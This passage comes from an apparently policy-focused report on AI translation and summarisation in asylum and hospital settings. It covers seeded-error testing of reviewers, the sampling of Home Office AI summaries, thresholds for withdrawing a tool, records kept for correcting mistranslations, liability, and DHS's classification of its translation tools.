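Warnings and other aids can also give people false confidence. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people tried to book a hotel room in a language they didn't speak. Seeing a back-translation made them much more confident but didn't improve the translations. They also cite research in which explanations of an AI system's answers made people more likely to trust wrong answers blindly. A warning is useful if it picks out the risky sentences, but a line on every document saying that AI can make mistakes gives the reviewer no reason to check any particular sentence more closely.

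Trained people who know both languages do better, but they still leave errors. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared specialists in language technology with translators, both correcting machine translations of specialised texts. The specialists' corrected texts averaged 1.6 terminology errors each and the translators' 2.6, both fewer than the raw output. Terminology made up 32% of the errors in the translators' versions, so those texts averaged about eight errors in total. Most of these were presumably not dangerous. But the translators' versions had more wrong terms than the specialists', so a language qualification alone may not be enough for technical material.

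The corrected Armenian discharge texts showed that correcting a draft can give a result at least as good as translating from scratch. However, an average quality score can rise even when a wrong dose remains in the text. None of these studies provides a detection rate that an asylum office or a hospital could adopt, so each office or hospital has to test its own reviewers.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

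A seeded error is one that a tester puts into a translation to see whether the reviewer finds it. The tester starts with a translation that two experienced translators have corrected, changes one detail, and slips it into the reviewer's normal queue. Documents from closed cases, with the names changed, are safest because a missed error in them can't hurt anyone. The tester should still keep a list of the test documents and remove them all afterwards.

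The planted errors should be as hard to spot as real ones, such as a dropped "not", a reversed date or a missing sentence. The best ones to use are mistakes the organisation's own tool has made. If the tester plants an absurd error, like the anti-tank missile in the Armenian advice on painkillers, almost everyone will find it, and the detection rate will greatly overstate how well reviewers catch real errors.

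Reviewers should know that the organisation runs such tests but not which documents contain them. Seeded documents have to be fairly rare, perhaps one in 20, or reviewers will read more suspiciously than usual. The tester should count unnecessary changes as well as missed errors, since someone who marks every sentence as doubtful will find every seeded error and be of little use. Managers shouldn't cut a reviewer's pay for missing a seeded error, because that would encourage reviewers to mark too many sentences as doubtful.

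Small tests give only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds 17 of 20 seeded errors, the measured rate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. With 85 out of 100, the range narrows to about 77% to 91%. If one document in 20 contains a seeded error, a reviewer would have to check 2,000 documents to encounter 100 of them. Most organisations will therefore have to combine the results of all reviewers in a language, and treat one person's score as a reason to talk with that reviewer.

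A manager can also use seeded errors to measure how much time pressure matters, by giving reviewers similar sets of test documents at the usual pace and at twice that pace, or by comparing the first hour of a shift with the last. If detection falls from 85% to 60% at the faster pace, reviewing faster saves money but lets through more than twice as many errors. To test for anchoring, the manager can ask other translators to translate the same documents from scratch, then check whether they get the altered details right.

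### Second reviews and random samples

Seeded errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake the tester thought of. To find others, an organisation can ask a second qualified reviewer to check a batch against the source without seeing the first reviewer's corrections.

The overlap between the two lists gives an estimate of how many errors both people missed. Suppose Ana finds 20 critical errors, Omar finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. Ana found 15 of Omar's 18, which suggests that she catches about 83%. Omar found 15 of Ana's 20, or 75%. Together they found 23 different errors, and the estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24, so they probably both missed one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the two people's mistakes are unrelated, but subtle errors are hard for everybody to find, so the true total is probably higher than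 24.

To find out how many errors remain in the documents it has released, the organisation needs to check a random sample of them. A computer should choose the sample from the whole list, including documents that staff produced at night or in a hurry, because a supervisor who picks files by hand may avoid the illegible ones. Complaints can't replace the sample, because people can't complain about errors they don't know about.

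If the sample contains no critical errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit for the true rate, which is three divided by the number of documents checked. After 300 clean documents, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean documents would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or just under 5%. If the organisation finds one critical error among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

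The people who check the sample also miss errors. If they catch 85% of critical errors, finding none in 300 documents shows only that the rate is below about 1.2%. Checking 300 discharge sheets would take about 36 hours at the average of 7.1 minutes each reported by Brewster, Tse and colleagues. A hospital can manage that for Spanish, but finding someone to do it in Somali may be much harder.

Each language needs its own sample. If 270 of the 300 documents are in Spanish and 30 are in Somali, finding no errors rules out error rates above about 1% for Spanish, but only those above about 10% for Somali. An office that handles 40 Tigrinya documents a year should have a second person check all of them.

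### The Home Office's AI summaries

The British Home Office has checked a sample of AI output in asylum cases, and some of the results are public. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of an asylum interview for the caseworker who will decide the claim. These summaries are easier to check than translations, because a checker can compare them with the transcript without knowing another language.

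According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists checked every summary in the 2024 pilot before a caseworker used it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, and a sample of decisions showed no difference in quality. But because the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, the pilot couldn't show whether caseworkers would have noticed them. In the evaluation's 11 interviews, nobody felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people usually don't notice their own automation bias.

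After the tool went into general use, specialists checked only a sample. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and 22% failed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. Summaries that failed or raised doubts went to a second review, where 30 out of 56 failed.

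If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate at the first check was probably between 17% and 28%. If the second review was correct, 30 of the 203 failed, or 15%, with a likely range of about 11% to 20%. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%. However, Open Rights Group calls the checks "dip sampling", which isn't necessarily random.

The Home Office also seems to have changed what counts as a failure. The pilot removed summaries with missing information. In the later checks, according to Illingworth, a summary failed if specialists judged it not useful for getting to know the case or scored it 2 or below for consistency. They separately scored whether it left out the most important facts, but that score couldn't make it fail. A summary that left out an arrest could therefore pass if the specialists still found it useful and consistent. The asylum seeker is the person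 most likely to notice the omission, and can correct the interview record, but doesn't see the summary.

Open Rights Group could only estimate the share of summaries checked, at 0.3%, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many the tool produced. Illingworth reaches a similar figure by multiplying the department's average of 17,515 cases a month by four, which gives about 70,000. But according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the tool became operational on 27 April. Three months of cases would be about 53,000, and 203 checks would be about 0.4% of that. The share would be higher if some of those cases had no summary.

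A random sample of 203 summaries gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, whether the tool produced 5,000 summaries or 70,000, so the small share sampled matters little for measurement. But nearly all claimants' summaries are outside the sample, and any protection for those claimants depends on the caseworker.

The Home Office considers this protection enough. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and can't use the tool to decide it. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports a later statement that trained caseworkers make the decisions, and that the department regularly monitors how the tools perform and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend the tools and commission an independent audit.

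Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved are time spent reading the transcript, so the saving depends on the summary replacing some of that reading. This is a serious concern, but the summary may instead have helped caseworkers read the whole transcript faster. Those in the pilot said it reminded them what the case was about, which can make a 50-page transcript quicker to read. The number of complaints doesn't show which explanation is right. Staff reported only seven problems to the feedback inbox in four months, which could mean that they missed bad summaries, or that they saw them and didn't report them.

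The Home Office could test whether review catches errors by planting some. It could give caseworkers closed cases in which the summary omits an important fact that is in the transcript, and count how many of their draft decisions take that fact into account.

### When to withdraw a tool for a language

An organisation should set its limits before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to excuse poor results. It first has to decide what share of released documents can contain a critical error. This ceiling is a matter of judgement, but one in 100 might be reasonable for discharge sheets, and one in 1,000 for asylum accounts, where a mistake is harder to undo. Dividing the ceiling by the share of errors that reviewers miss gives the highest rate of critical errors the organisation can accept in the AI drafts.

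| Errors that reviewers find | Highest acceptable rate in drafts: discharge sheets | Highest acceptable rate in drafts: asylum accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 85% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 20% | 2% |

If reviewers find 85% of critical errors, the hospital should withdraw the tool for a language once seven in 100 randomly chosen drafts contain one. The true rate could be as low as 3%, so the hospital will sometimes withdraw a tool that was good enough. That costs money and causes some delay, but waiting for certainty could do a patient much more harm. The hospital should also withdraw the tool at 10%, even if the table gives a higher limit, because the table depends on a detection rate that nobody can measure very precisely. If reviewers find fewer than 70% of seeded errors, the hospital should stop using AI drafts in that language until it has retrained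 or replaced the reviewers.

The limits for asylum accounts are so low that most agencies will struggle to show that they meet them. By the rule of three, an agency would have to check 3,000 documents and find no critical errors to show that fewer than one in 1,000 has one, and few offices will ever have 3,000 statements in Tigrinya. Adding a second, independent reviewer raises the acceptable rate in the drafts from 0.7% to 4.4%, because two people who each find 85% of critical errors would together miss only about 2%. An agency that can't arrange a second reviewer, or can't test the tool on enough accounts, should keep to human translation.

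Some errors should lead to a pause without any calculation. If a critical error gets past review in an asylum account or a dosing instruction, the organisation should stop using the tool for that kind of document in that language until it knows the cause and has searched recent documents for the same fault. It should do the same after one critical error in a text that nobody reviews, such as a canteen menu that omits an allergy warning. The organisation left such texts unreviewed because it thought a mistake would cause inconvenience at worst, and the error shows that this was wrong.

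The tools need new tests when their underlying model changes. Bot Mutiny reports that the Home Office tools run on GPT-4 and that OpenAI plans to retire it in January. Open Rights Group names a related model, GPT-4o. A replacement will probably be better on average, but the results from the 203 summaries won't show where the new model fails.

An institution that withdraws a translation tool should give people another form of language help. If a hospital stops using AI for Somali discharge sheets, an interpreter can explain the sheet by telephone while a translator prepares the written version. The hospital can keep using the tool for Spanish. Before it uses the tool for Somali again, it should test the new version on documents the developers haven't seen, because they may have fixed only the mistakes the hospital reported.

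## Who answers for a mistranslation, and how it is put right

Some errors will get past even a well-tested reviewer. The person affected may then have to prove to officials who don't understand their language what they said. A Somali asylum seeker in Britain did this in January 2026 because the Home Office had recorded his interview. His problem came from a human interpreter and a faulty transcript, but he would have needed the same evidence to challenge an AI translation.

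### One statement, from discovery to remedy

The man appears as DH in the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-003090* (2026). He said he had worked as a driver for Somalia's Ministry of Internal Security and that a caller from Al Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, had threatened to kill him unless he worked for them. The Home Office accepted he would be in danger if this was true, but it didn't believe him because he seemed to keep naming different employers. Its notes of his screening interview recorded him saying that he drove for the police. The transcript of his main interview had "Ministry of Information" in one answer and "Ministry of International Security" in another.

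On the day of his first appeal hearing, DH disputed the transcript. The judge refused to adjourn to have it checked against the audio, and dismissed the appeal in May 2025, relying on the contradiction. DH then obtained a certified translation of the relevant part of the recording. He had said "Ministry of Internal Security", which the transcript left out, and had never said "Ministry of Information". The word "International" came from the interpreter.

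The Home Office conceded the point, and the Upper Tribunal kept none of the earlier findings and ordered a new hearing before a different judge. Names like this are easy to get wrong, and the judge herself writes "Ministry of Internal Affairs" in one paragraph of the ruling.

About nine months after the dismissal, DH won another hearing, but not protection. The police answer may still cause him trouble, because the Home Office doesn't record screening interviews. He had argued that this was unfair, but the tribunal didn't need to decide the point.

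When an agency discovers a mistranslation itself, it should tell the applicant and any lawyer, and halt any deportation that depends on the asylum refusal. It should put the corrected translation in the file beside the old one, warn everyone who relied on the old one, and reconsider the decision. It should then search other files for the same error, since software that confuses two Somali ministries in one file may confuse them in others.

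### The translation record

An agency can trace an AI error only if it kept a record of each step.

| What the agency should keep | What nobody can prove without it |
|---|---|
| The source text or audio | What the person said, and so whether the translation was wrong |
| The unedited AI output | Whether the software or the reviewer made the error |
| The tool, its version and the date | Which other files the same fault may have affected |
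| The reviewer's name or staff number | Whether the reviewer was qualified and independent |
| The changes the reviewer made | Whether the reviewer corrected the draft, left it alone or made it worse |
| The sign-off, with its date and the level of review | Whether anyone checked the translation before officials used it |

The source is the most important record because a translator can use it to show the error even if everything else is lost. Without it, the other records can show only that staff followed the procedure. Rerunning the source through the same app won't replace a missing draft, because suppliers update their models and many tools vary their wording from one run to the next.

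EU authorities must keep recordings of asylum interviews for ten years after the final decision, or until the person becomes a citizen of an EU country. The *Practical Guide on the Audio Recording of Personal Interviews* (2025), from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), advises them to lock the files and log who opens or edits them, when and why. But the duty to record doesn't cover registration or screening interviews, so the gap that affected DH exists there too. For applicants who use sign language, an audio recording captures only the interpreter's version.

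The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is too short for asylum cases. *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice* (Durdiyeva, 2026), a study of 271 Upper Tribunal decisions, reports an average wait of 63 weeks in the immigration tribunals in Britain, where the Act doesn't apply. An agency that kept its AI drafts for only six months would delete them long before a typical hearing. Agencies should keep the whole translation record for as long as they keep the recording.

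### How courts treat translation errors

An applicant who appeals usually has to show that the translation was wrong and that the error could have affected the outcome. American courts call the second requirement prejudice.

The Ninth Circuit's *Perez-Lastor v. INS* (2000) is a leading US case. Martin Perez-Lastor, a K'iche' speaker from Guatemala, told an immigration judge twice that he could barely understand the interpreter. When the judge asked where in Guatemala he had lived, he said it was the town the judge had just mentioned, but the judge hadn't mentioned one. The appeal court looked for three kinds of evidence and found them all: specific mistranslated words, answers that didn't fit the questions, and the witness's complaints that he didn't understand. Two of the three judges also found prejudice, because bad interpreting could explain several of the contradictions that had led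 the authorities to disbelieve him. They ordered a new hearing and barred the use of his earlier testimony.

Nobody had preserved Perez-Lastor's original words. The majority didn't hold this against him, writing, "All we have is the garble produced by the translator." The dissenting judge would have rejected the claim because Perez-Lastor hadn't identified which exchanges the interpreter got wrong or what he would otherwise have said. On that view, a lost recording can defeat a valid claim, since mistranslations are very hard to identify without the original words. The majority's view has lasted, and the Ninth Circuit (2018) relied on the case when it ordered a new hearing for Aymo because of incompetent translation.

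*Perez-Lastor* may be less useful to applicants when AI did the translating. The garbled English in that case was itself evidence for the applicant, but a current model would probably have turned the same misunderstandings into clear sentences. Someone whose account went through an app may have no odd answers to point to, and if he never saw the English, he won't have complained about it either. That leaves direct evidence of mistranslated words, which depends on having his original words.

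British tribunals also consider whether poor interpreting affected the outcome. In *TS (interpreters) Eritrea* (2019), the Upper Tribunal said that an applicant who proves inadequate interpreting is still unlikely to win if nothing suggests that it affected the result. DH easily met this test because the first judge had relied on words that the recording disproved. The Upper Tribunal also expects lawyers to raise any problem during the hearing.

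In Canada, applicants don't have to prove actual prejudice, but they must object at the first opportunity. In *Mohammadian v. Canada* (2001), the Federal Court of Appeal ruled against an Iranian Kurd because he hadn't complained about the interpreter during the sitting in question. The court applied this rule where it is reasonable to expect an objection. It would be hard to call that expectation reasonable for someone who dictated a statement in Dari and couldn't read the English version.

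Durdiyeva found that applicants and their lawyers are often expected to spot translation errors, even when they have no way to detect them. One judge relied on an applicant's statement that he was happy with the interpreter, although the man was illiterate and spoke no English. The Upper Tribunal found that this was an error, since he could hardly have known how his answers sounded in English. In another case, the tribunal refused to blame an applicant for a mistake by the translation company his lawyers had hired.

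In Britain, a missing interview recording is a weaker ground for appeal than one might expect. The Court of Appeal's *Dirshe* (2005) established that applicants who couldn't afford a representative at their interview should have it taped and receive a copy. But under the Upper Tribunal's *MB (admissible evidence; interview records) Iran* (2012), a tribunal can admit the written record even if officials ignored a request to tape the interview. The Court of Appeal held in *JA (Afghanistan)* (2014), as summarised by the Inner Temple Library, that the tribunal must then consider carefully how much weight to give the record.

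A fairer rule would stop an agency from using a disputed passage against an applicant when the agency failed to keep the source. Otherwise, poor record-keeping makes an agency harder to challenge. None of these rulings goes that far. In the EU, the recording prevails if there is doubt about what the applicant said, but that doesn't settle what happens when the agency has lost the recording. The EUAA advises authorities to have a procedure for lost files and, at a minimum, to note the problem in the applicant's file.

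### What the person should receive

Most people affected by a mistranslation never reach an appeal court, so they need a chance to correct it earlier. Existing law partly provides for this.

| What the person needs | What existing law gives | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI translated their words | From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require notice when a high-risk system helps decide a case | Notice in every serious case, including who checked the translation |
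| A human instead | Interpreters in US healthcare, US immigration court and EU asylum interviews | A human on request for asylum statements and detention grievances |
| A copy in their own language | EU authorities must tell applicants everything in the interview record, through an interpreter if necessary | A written or recorded copy to keep |
| Time to correct errors | EU applicants can usually comment before the decision, and US patients can ask for changes to their medical records | A fixed period, such as 14 days, with an interpreter's help |
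| A way to challenge a decision | Ordinary appeals, with access to the recording in the EU | A right to reopen a case when a serious translation error comes to light later |

The EU's right to correct has an exception. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, authorities don't have to ask the applicant for comments on the interview report or transcript if national law allows the recording as evidence on appeal. The applicant may then discover a mistake only after a refusal. The regulation also guarantees access to the recording only on appeal, so an applicant who does get to comment earlier may have to work from memory.

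Italy has planned stronger safeguards. Under a 2024 draft decree described by DataGuidance, officials would film the interview, software would transcribe it into Italian, and someone would read the transcript to the applicant in a language they understand. If the applicant appealed, the court could get both the film and the transcript. The applicant could catch errors early, during the reading, and the film would preserve the original words in case they missed any.

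In the US, the White House budget office (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' use of high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists remedies or appeals for affected people among the requirements. An agency's argument that a translation is only background to its decision would be as weak here as under the EU's AI Act.

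A right to object is useful only if people know about it. Durdiyeva describes a young asylum seeker who said his interpreter hadn't understood Sudanese Arabic. He had signed a form confirming that he understood the interpreter, and later explained he hadn't known he could complain. The judge dismissed his objections as lacking substance. Staff should therefore tell people at the start that they can complain, and that refusing AI or reporting an error won't count against them.

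### Dividing responsibility

An asylum appeal decides whether a refusal can stand, not who is responsible for a mistranslation. In DH's case, the appeal judge said the first judge was not at fault, but did not blame anyone else. Where the law does not make clear who is responsible, the best guide is what each party could have prevented.

Suppose software, not a person, had changed DH's ministry. The tool's maker should answer for misleading claims about its accuracy in Somali, for known faults it didn't disclose, and for changing the model without warning. A contractor that runs the service should be responsible for using the approved version and supplying the qualified reviewers it promised. The reviewer should answer for the comparison they signed, provided they had the source and enough time.

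The official who decides the claim has a separate duty to consider innocent explanations before treating a discrepancy as a lie. Durdiyeva cites a case in which an Iraqi Kurd's documents named both Erbil and Makhmour as his home. Erbil was also the name of the wider region, so the judge compared this to saying "Camden" in one place and "London" in another. The judge criticised the Home Office for not exploring such explanations. An official who finds two similar ministry names in an AI translation should likewise check the recording before concluding that the claimant lied.

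The agency that deploys the AI should carry the main responsibility towards the applicant, because it chose to use AI for asylum accounts and decides which languages to test, what records to keep and how much review to buy. The applicant has no contract with the supplier and may not know its name. The agency can correct the decision first and recover its costs from the supplier later, though suppliers' standard terms usually limit their liability. Applicants to UN agencies need a different route to redress because those agencies are largely immune from lawsuits.

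Compensation is more plausible in medicine than in asylum cases. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt product liability rules that cover software. Under these rules, a patient injured by a defective tool can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. The rules cover physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not the loss of asylum itself.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

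The reviewer is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the translation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A poorly paid reviewer who receives 40 AI drafts a day is in that position.

Human interpreters are already scapegoated for systemic failures, according to a 2025 House of Lords report cited by Durdiyeva. Members of the ITI (2019), a British professional body, also complained that interpreters were automatically assumed to have caused any errors. The Lords report also found that interpreters' pay was inadequate, and one interpreter showed Durdiyeva an offer of £64.71 for three hours in court, or about £21.60 an hour. The Ministry of Justice promised better pay under new contracts planned from October 2026, but with the same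 main provider.

AI makes it possible to pay a certified translator for little more than a signature. The British law firm Clarkslegal warns in *AI vs Home Office approved translations* that a translation may come entirely from AI and become acceptable once a certified translator signs it, without the client knowing. If an agency allows 20 minutes for a 2,000-word statement that needs nearly three hours of bilingual revision, it has in effect decided that nobody will compare the translation with the original line by line. The agency shouldn't then be able to use the signature as proof that the translation was checked that way.

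The file should show how long the reviewer had and whether they asked for more time. Reviewers need the right to refuse an unsuitable draft and to sign only for the check they made. Contracts shouldn't make freelancers pay for errors that a rushed system made likely. A reviewer who signs without opening the source, or hides a conflict of interest, should still answer for it.

### Contract terms

The deployer can settle many of these points before it buys a tool. Its contract should contain at least these terms:

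- The supplier may not use the agency's texts, recordings or translations to train AI or for any other purpose of its own.
- The supplier deletes its copies as soon as the agency has stored the translation record, and it names every company and country that handles the data.
- The supplier provides test results for each language and direction, including the number of critical errors, and lets the agency publish them.
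- The agency and an independent auditor may inspect the logs and test the tool with their own material.
- The supplier reports a leak or a newly found critical fault within 24 hours, and gives notice before it changes the model.
- The agency may stop using the tool for one language or altogether, without a penalty, and keeps access to its records.

The deletion term and the ten-year record don't conflict, as long as the agency keeps its own copy of the record. If the only copy of the AI draft is on the supplier's servers, deleting it protects the applicant's privacy but destroys evidence they may need.

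US federal purchasing rules already include some of these protections. According to JD Supra's summary, a supplier may keep agency data only when the contract requires it, and needs the agency's express consent to train publicly or commercially available AI on non-public data. But OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) probably exempts common commercial software in which AI is only an added feature. A translate button in an ordinary word processor could therefore fall outside the rules, even when an officer uses it on an asylum statement. Agencies should switch such features off or apply the same terms to them.

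### If an account leaks

A persecutor who obtains a leaked asylum account can learn where the applicant is, what they have said and who helped them. If Al Shabaab obtained DH's statement, its members would learn that he had worked for the ministry and reported their threat. They might look for his relatives or the colleagues he named. The Upper Tribunal granted him anonymity for this kind of reason, but a translation supplier could hold the full statement with his name on it.

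Revealing even that someone has applied for asylum can endanger them, because some governments treat applying as disloyalty. EU law therefore bars authorities from revealing an application to the alleged persecutors. US regulations also restrict disclosure of asylum records without the applicant's written consent. Even so, in November 2022, ICE accidentally posted on its website the names, birth dates, nationalities and detention locations of more than 6,000 people who had sought protection.

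Medical translations carry similar risks. A discharge sheet may reveal HIV, an abortion or injuries from rape to a family or community that would punish the patient. US hospitals generally need a privacy agreement with any supplier that handles identifiable patient records for them, so a nurse who pastes a sheet into a personal chatbot account is probably breaking the rules. British lawyers who put client documents into a public chatbot face the loss of confidentiality and legal privilege that Mondaq describes.

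Removing names before translation helps, but it isn't enough. A driver for a particular ministry who fled a particular town in a particular month may be easy to identify. Replacing every name with a letter can also cause errors, for example if the software gets a woman's gender wrong. It is safer to leave the names in and use an approved closed system that only the people working on the case can access.

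After a leak, the agency should warn the applicant quickly, through a human interpreter, and ask who else may be in danger. It should also reassess the claim, because the leak may have created a risk that didn't exist when the person applied. If the agency has already refused protection, it should suspend deportation until the reassessment is complete.

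## What the Department of Homeland Security would need to do

Asylum seekers usually deal with three DHS agencies before they see a judge: ICE, USCIS and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which questions people at the border. These agencies produce some AI translations with their own tools, and applicants bring others. DHS could make both kinds much safer without waiting for Congress, because most of the necessary steps require only a policy change.

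### Which translation tools DHS uses

Federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI at least once a year. DHS posted its latest full version in January 2026 and updated it in July. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 83 uses of AI at CBP and 51 at ICE, where the total had nearly doubled in a year. Published accounts of this inventory and the 2024 one describe several tools that involve translation:

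- ICE's Real-Time Language Translation Services, developed with Microsoft Azure, helps staff talk to people who don't speak English, including in immigration interviews.
- ICE uses Palantir software with commercial language models to sort tips from the public and translate some of them, according to Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*.
- ICE also has tools that translate and extract information from emails and mobile phones, which Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* found in the 2024 inventory.
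- Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's criminal investigation branch, plans to use AI to analyse translated text, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* reports.
- CBP's Babel searches social media to help decide which travellers need extra screening. Immigration Impact, a blog of the American Immigration Council, lists AI translation among its functions.

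These accounts mention no translation tool at USCIS, which had 18 uses of AI in 2024.

The list is probably incomplete. Lawfare reports that, according to records released in a lawsuit, ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory showed 23. Staff can also translate with tools built mainly for other purposes. *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that ICE is planning an assistant that would give employees secure access to large language models, and any such model can translate a letter. Free apps may not appear in the inventory either. Futurism's *Language Barrier* cites a Guardian report that immigration officials were told to use Google Translate or Microsoft Translator with people they detained.

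### How ICE's live translation tool became high-impact

ICE was still developing the live tool when DHS published its 2024 inventory. Under the rules of the time, DHS had to say whether each tool affected people's rights, and it decided that this one didn't. Part of its reasoning, as quoted in Just Security, was that the tool "will not be used alone for materials vital to an individual's rights or benefits". That was a promise about how officers would behave, and it didn't specify what they would use alongside the tool. A telephone interpreter would be a real safeguard, unlike an officer who speaks only English.

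In January 2026 the inventory listed the translation tool as not yet in use. In July, DHS changed the entry to show that ICE had been using it since June 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the tool as high-impact. The only tool FedScoop found that DHS had upgraded to high-impact in July was an airport screening assistant, so the translation tool must already have had that label in January. So DHS had recognised the risk by then, but the public had no way of knowing that officers were already using the tool.

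Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that ICE had hidden this from the public, "intentionally or not". There may be an innocent explanation, such as a small trial that nobody reported to the staff who compile the inventory. Either way, people interviewed through the tool that year had less reason to ask whether software had translated their answers, and their lawyers less reason to request the recordings.

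Bowman also praised the July entry as good disclosure, because it names the supplier, the risks and the steps ICE takes to reduce them. But a list of risks doesn't show how often they occur. A lawyer whose client speaks Tigrinya needs to know the rate of critical errors in translations from Tigrinya into English, and whether anyone who knows both languages checked the interview.

DHS can fill in every required field without publishing such figures. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GAO found the required information in the January inventory, but adds that the entries give little detail about how immigration enforcement tools perform. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026), however, argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's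 minimal standards.

### The rules for high-impact AI

The high-impact label matters because of OMB's memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses such a tool must follow a set of minimum practices:

- test the tool before using it, and assess its likely impact;
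- monitor it for harm;
- train the people who use it, and give them a way to step in;
- have a fail-safe that limits the damage when it goes wrong;
- let affected people appeal, and let users send feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or "safely discontinue" the tool. ICE could therefore use its translation tool in 2025 without all these safeguards, but not after the deadline. DHS did not publish its updated risk information until July. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of CDT, told FedScoop that this left big questions about what had happened between April and July with tools whose entries had lacked that information.

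The memo exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices, though agencies should still apply them where practicable. This exemption is open to misuse. In July, ICE reclassified its licence-plate reader as a pilot and deleted the information about safeguards, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. If ICE did the same with the translation tool, detainees could lose the required protections while officers kept using it as before.

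An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the minimum practices. A revised DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of DHS's own AI requirements, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Bowman objects that the directive provides for no independent review of a waiver, no public notice and no expiry date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, and OMB's memo requires agencies to publish their waivers for high-impact tools with a justification, as Hunton notes. Publication partly fills the gap, but it only informs people that a safeguard has been waived.

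### Does a human in the loop change the label?

DHS classed 51 of the AI uses it had active in January 2026 as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 belonged to categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but DHS decided that they weren't, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS reasoned that the tool only supports a decision that people make.

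Just Security criticised this reasoning in early 2025, when the previous rules used the same phrase, "a principal basis". It argued that "a" principal basis need only be an important factor, not the main one, and that DHS seemed to treat almost any human review as enough to avoid the label. Officers would probably use the live translation tool to explain rights and deadlines, so a mistranslation could cause someone to lose a right even if an officer had read the output. DHS had made the same argument about translations of material from phones and emails, which can be used in an investigation or prosecution.

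Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, adds that people can't unsee an AI's output or easily tell what it left out. Froude's main example is a surveillance tower that alerts border agents when it detects a person. The argument is stronger for translation, because an officer who doesn't know Pashto can't tell whether the software changed "I" to "we", whereas a border agent can drive to the spot and see whether the tower detected a man or a cow.

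There is a reasonable case for DHS's reading. If every tool that contributed something to a decision were high-impact, the label would cover ordinary search software, and staff would have less time to examine the dangerous tools. DHS is also far from the most reluctant department to use it. It applied the label to 23% of its inventory, compared with less than 1% at the health department, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

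Human review can also be a real check. Peter Hatch, an HSI intelligence official, said at an event in Washington that his investigators have to verify AI output against source documents, because defence lawyers can demand the inputs and outputs. Suppose HSI uses AI to search 10,000 Spanish messages, and a bilingual investigator then revises the translations of the 20 that seem relevant. The charges would be based on translations the investigator had revised, but the software could still have mistranslated a message among the other 9,980 that would have helped the defence.

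Under the Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, human oversight doesn't by itself take a hiring tool out of the high-impact category. For that, the official has to review the supporting data independently, evaluate the reasoning and adopt the result. This guidance doesn't govern immigration interviews, but the same test would work there. The supporting data for a translation is the original speech or text, so only someone who understands it can review it independently. DHS's argument therefore holds when a qualified reviewer has compared the translation with the source, but not when an officer has read only the English.

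By that test, ICE's live translation tool is high-impact whenever an officer relies on it in an interview without an interpreter. CBP's social media translations are also high-impact if an officer who can't read the original post might turn a traveller away because of the translation.

### Asylum referral without an interview

Until July 2026, USCIS interviewed everyone who applied to it for asylum. A new interim rule lets its officers send some applications to immigration court without an interview, based on the written file. USCIS estimates that officers could do this to 132,167 new applicants a year, in addition to those already in the backlog. The estimate covers people barred from asylum, for example because they applied more than a year after arriving, and people an officer would refuse as a matter of discretion. It leaves out people whose claims look too weak on the merits, because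 DHS has no figure for them.

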